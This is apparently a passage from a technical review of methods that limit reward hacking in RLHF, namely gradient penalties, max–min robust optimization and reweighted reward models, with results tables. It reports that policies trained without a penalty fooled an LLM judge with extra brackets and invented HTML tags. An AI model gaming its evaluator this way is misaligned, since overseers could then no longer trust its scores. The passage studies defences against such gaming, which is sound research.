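| Arithmetic, judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Arithmetic, judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Arithmetic, fixed rules | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
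| Arithmetic, fixed rules | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

Without a penalty, policies fooled the judge by adding extra brackets and inventing HTML tags, and the gradient grew as the hacking began. The gradient penalty prevented this and beat the KL penalty in every comparison. Even with it, the smaller policy reached only 41.0% when the judge supplied the reward, compared with 56.2% when fixed rules did.

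The penalty also helped when fixed rules checked the answers. Those rules awarded separate points for formatting, and the policy trained without the penalty focused too much on earning those points. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the penalty raised accuracy from 54.8% to 57.6%, mainly because the policy without it got worse at the harder questions after step 250. The researchers call this reward hacking as well. A simpler explanation is that the penalty makes training more stable in general, in which case more accurate rewards explain only part of its advantage.

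A more direct test used the gold-reward design and repeatedly replaced the KL reference model. After each of these resets, the gradient grew and then shrank, and the proxy's Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's current outputs fell as the gradient shrank. On summaries of Reddit posts, the resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed KL strength matched that result. The resets did not help a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, whose win rate was 82.5% without them and 82.0% with them.

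The drawback of a gradient penalty is that it rules out any solution that depends on precision. For example, the arithmetic policies followed the required format slightly less well.

### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Max–min optimization trains the policy against a set of rewards, any of which could be the true one, instead of trusting a single proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) includes every reward that has a given correlation ρ with the proxy on the outputs of a reference policy. All rewards are scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under that policy. Training then looks for the policy that scores highest under its least favorable reward in the set.

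Let p be the normalized proxy. Any reward in the set is ρp + √(1 − ρ²)·n, where n has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with p. The first part is what the proxy reveals about the true reward, and n is everything it misses. Write a for the trained policy's average proxy score. Write χ² for the variance, over the reference policy's outputs, of how many times more likely the trained policy is to produce each one. The least favorable n is low wherever the policy has increased an output's probability by more than the proxy score accounts for, which gives a worst-case result of

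ρa − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − a²).

Suppose training raises the average proxy score by one standard deviation (a = 1) with χ² = 2. If ρ = 0.9, the true reward must improve by at least 0.46 standard deviations. If ρ = 0.4, it could fall by as much as 0.52.

The χ² term penalizes concentration on rare outputs far more than KL does. Confining the policy to 1% of its original outputs gives a KL of 4.6 nats, but a χ² of 99. A correlation measured on the reference policy's outputs provides no information about outputs that policy never produces, so the worst case for those is unlimited. The method therefore assumes that the overseer is accurate to a known degree, on average, on outputs the reference policy produces, and that it could be wrong by any amount on others.

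Liu, Sun and Zheng tested this in four simulated control tasks and in RLHF, where a 70-million-parameter model served as the proxy reward and an 8-billion-parameter model as the true reward. They compared it with ORPO, an earlier method that maximizes the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². The table shows the true reward, where higher is better.

| Task | Reference policy | ORPO | Max–min |
|---|---|---|---|
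| Traffic control | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic response | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| RLHF | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

Max–min had a better worst-case result than ORPO in every task, as expected, since it optimizes for the worst case. The difference was small for watering tomatoes (−1.37 against −1.51) and large in the other tasks. In the pandemic task, max–min improved on the reference policy while ORPO did worse. In RLHF, max–min's gain was about a third smaller than ORPO's. ORPO had an advantage in these comparisons because its setting came from a search that used the true reward.

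The results depend heavily on the assumed correlation, ρ. The researchers report results for nine values of ρ, from 0.1 to 0.9, on each of the four control tasks. Only 13 of the 36 resulting policies beat the reference policy on true reward. In traffic control, only the policies for ρ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.4 did, while 0.5 gave a true reward of −1,034 and 0.9 gave −1,337. A low value makes the method too cautious, and a high value makes it rely too much on the proxy.

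The proof doesn't rule out these failures. It guarantees that true reward improves by at least the worst-case result, but the reported worst-case results over the full set were negative in every task. The proof therefore didn't guarantee an improvement even where true reward rose. An unchanged reference policy has a worst-case result of zero, so training had not found the policy with the best worst-case result.

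Developers could estimate ρ by obtaining true scores for a sample of the reference policy's outputs. With 100 outputs and a measured correlation of 0.4, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.55. In traffic control, that interval includes some settings that helped and some that did harm.

A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration in traffic. This assumption narrows the set of possible true rewards, so the policy can be less cautious, and the true reward in the pandemic task rose further, to −9.9. The variant's worst-case advantage shrank when the researchers added features missing from the proxy, such as the political cost of restrictions.

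### Moving the region of accuracy with the policy

Developers can also keep the overseer accurate by updating it instead of restricting the policy. The most direct way is to collect new human comparisons of the policy's current outputs and retrain the overseer on them. This sacrifices the least capability, because the policy can change in any way that people can still judge, but it requires the most human labor. If each update needs 10,000 comparisons and each comparison takes a minute, every update requires about 170 hours of work.

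Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid new labels by reweighting the old ones. They multiply the loss on each original comparison by

w = [π(y_c|x) π(y_r|x)] / [π_ref(y_c|x) π_ref(y_r|x)],

where π is the current policy and π_ref is the one that wrote the answers. If the current policy is four times as likely to write the chosen answer and half as likely to write the rejected one, the pair gets a weight of 2. Reweighting helps because a reward model of limited size can't fit human preferences everywhere. It makes the model fit better where the policy is now, at the expense of accuracy elsewhere.

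With unlimited comparisons, the weighted loss gives the best reward model of that size for the current policy's outputs. With limited data, the upper bound on the model's error grows in proportion to the largest weight, which can be enormous for text. If each of an answer's 100 tokens has become 10% more likely, the answer's ratio is 1.1^100, or about 13,800. The researchers therefore raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns 13,800 into 1.01, and adjusted them further to limit extreme values. As a result, the old comparisons counted almost equally in the language experiments.

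Reweighting also can't teach the reward model about an exploit that doesn't appear in the original comparisons. It depends on the old data already covering the region the policy is moving into.

The experiments used a gold model with 8 billion parameters. After every 100,000 samples, the researchers retrained the reward model and reset the KL reference to the current policy. With three stages, the win rate for Reddit summaries rose from 62.9% to 73.6% for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy and from 64.9% to 79.8% for a 6.9-billion-parameter one. On general instructions, the gains were only about three points. Retraining more often gave worse results, which Ackermann and colleagues attribute to PPO's value estimates needing time to recover after each change.

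In a separate comparison with a single random seed, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of the time. Moving the KL reference without retraining the reward model raised the win rate to 67.5%, and adding the reweighted reward model raised it to 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Most of the two-stage gain therefore came from letting the policy move further from its starting point.
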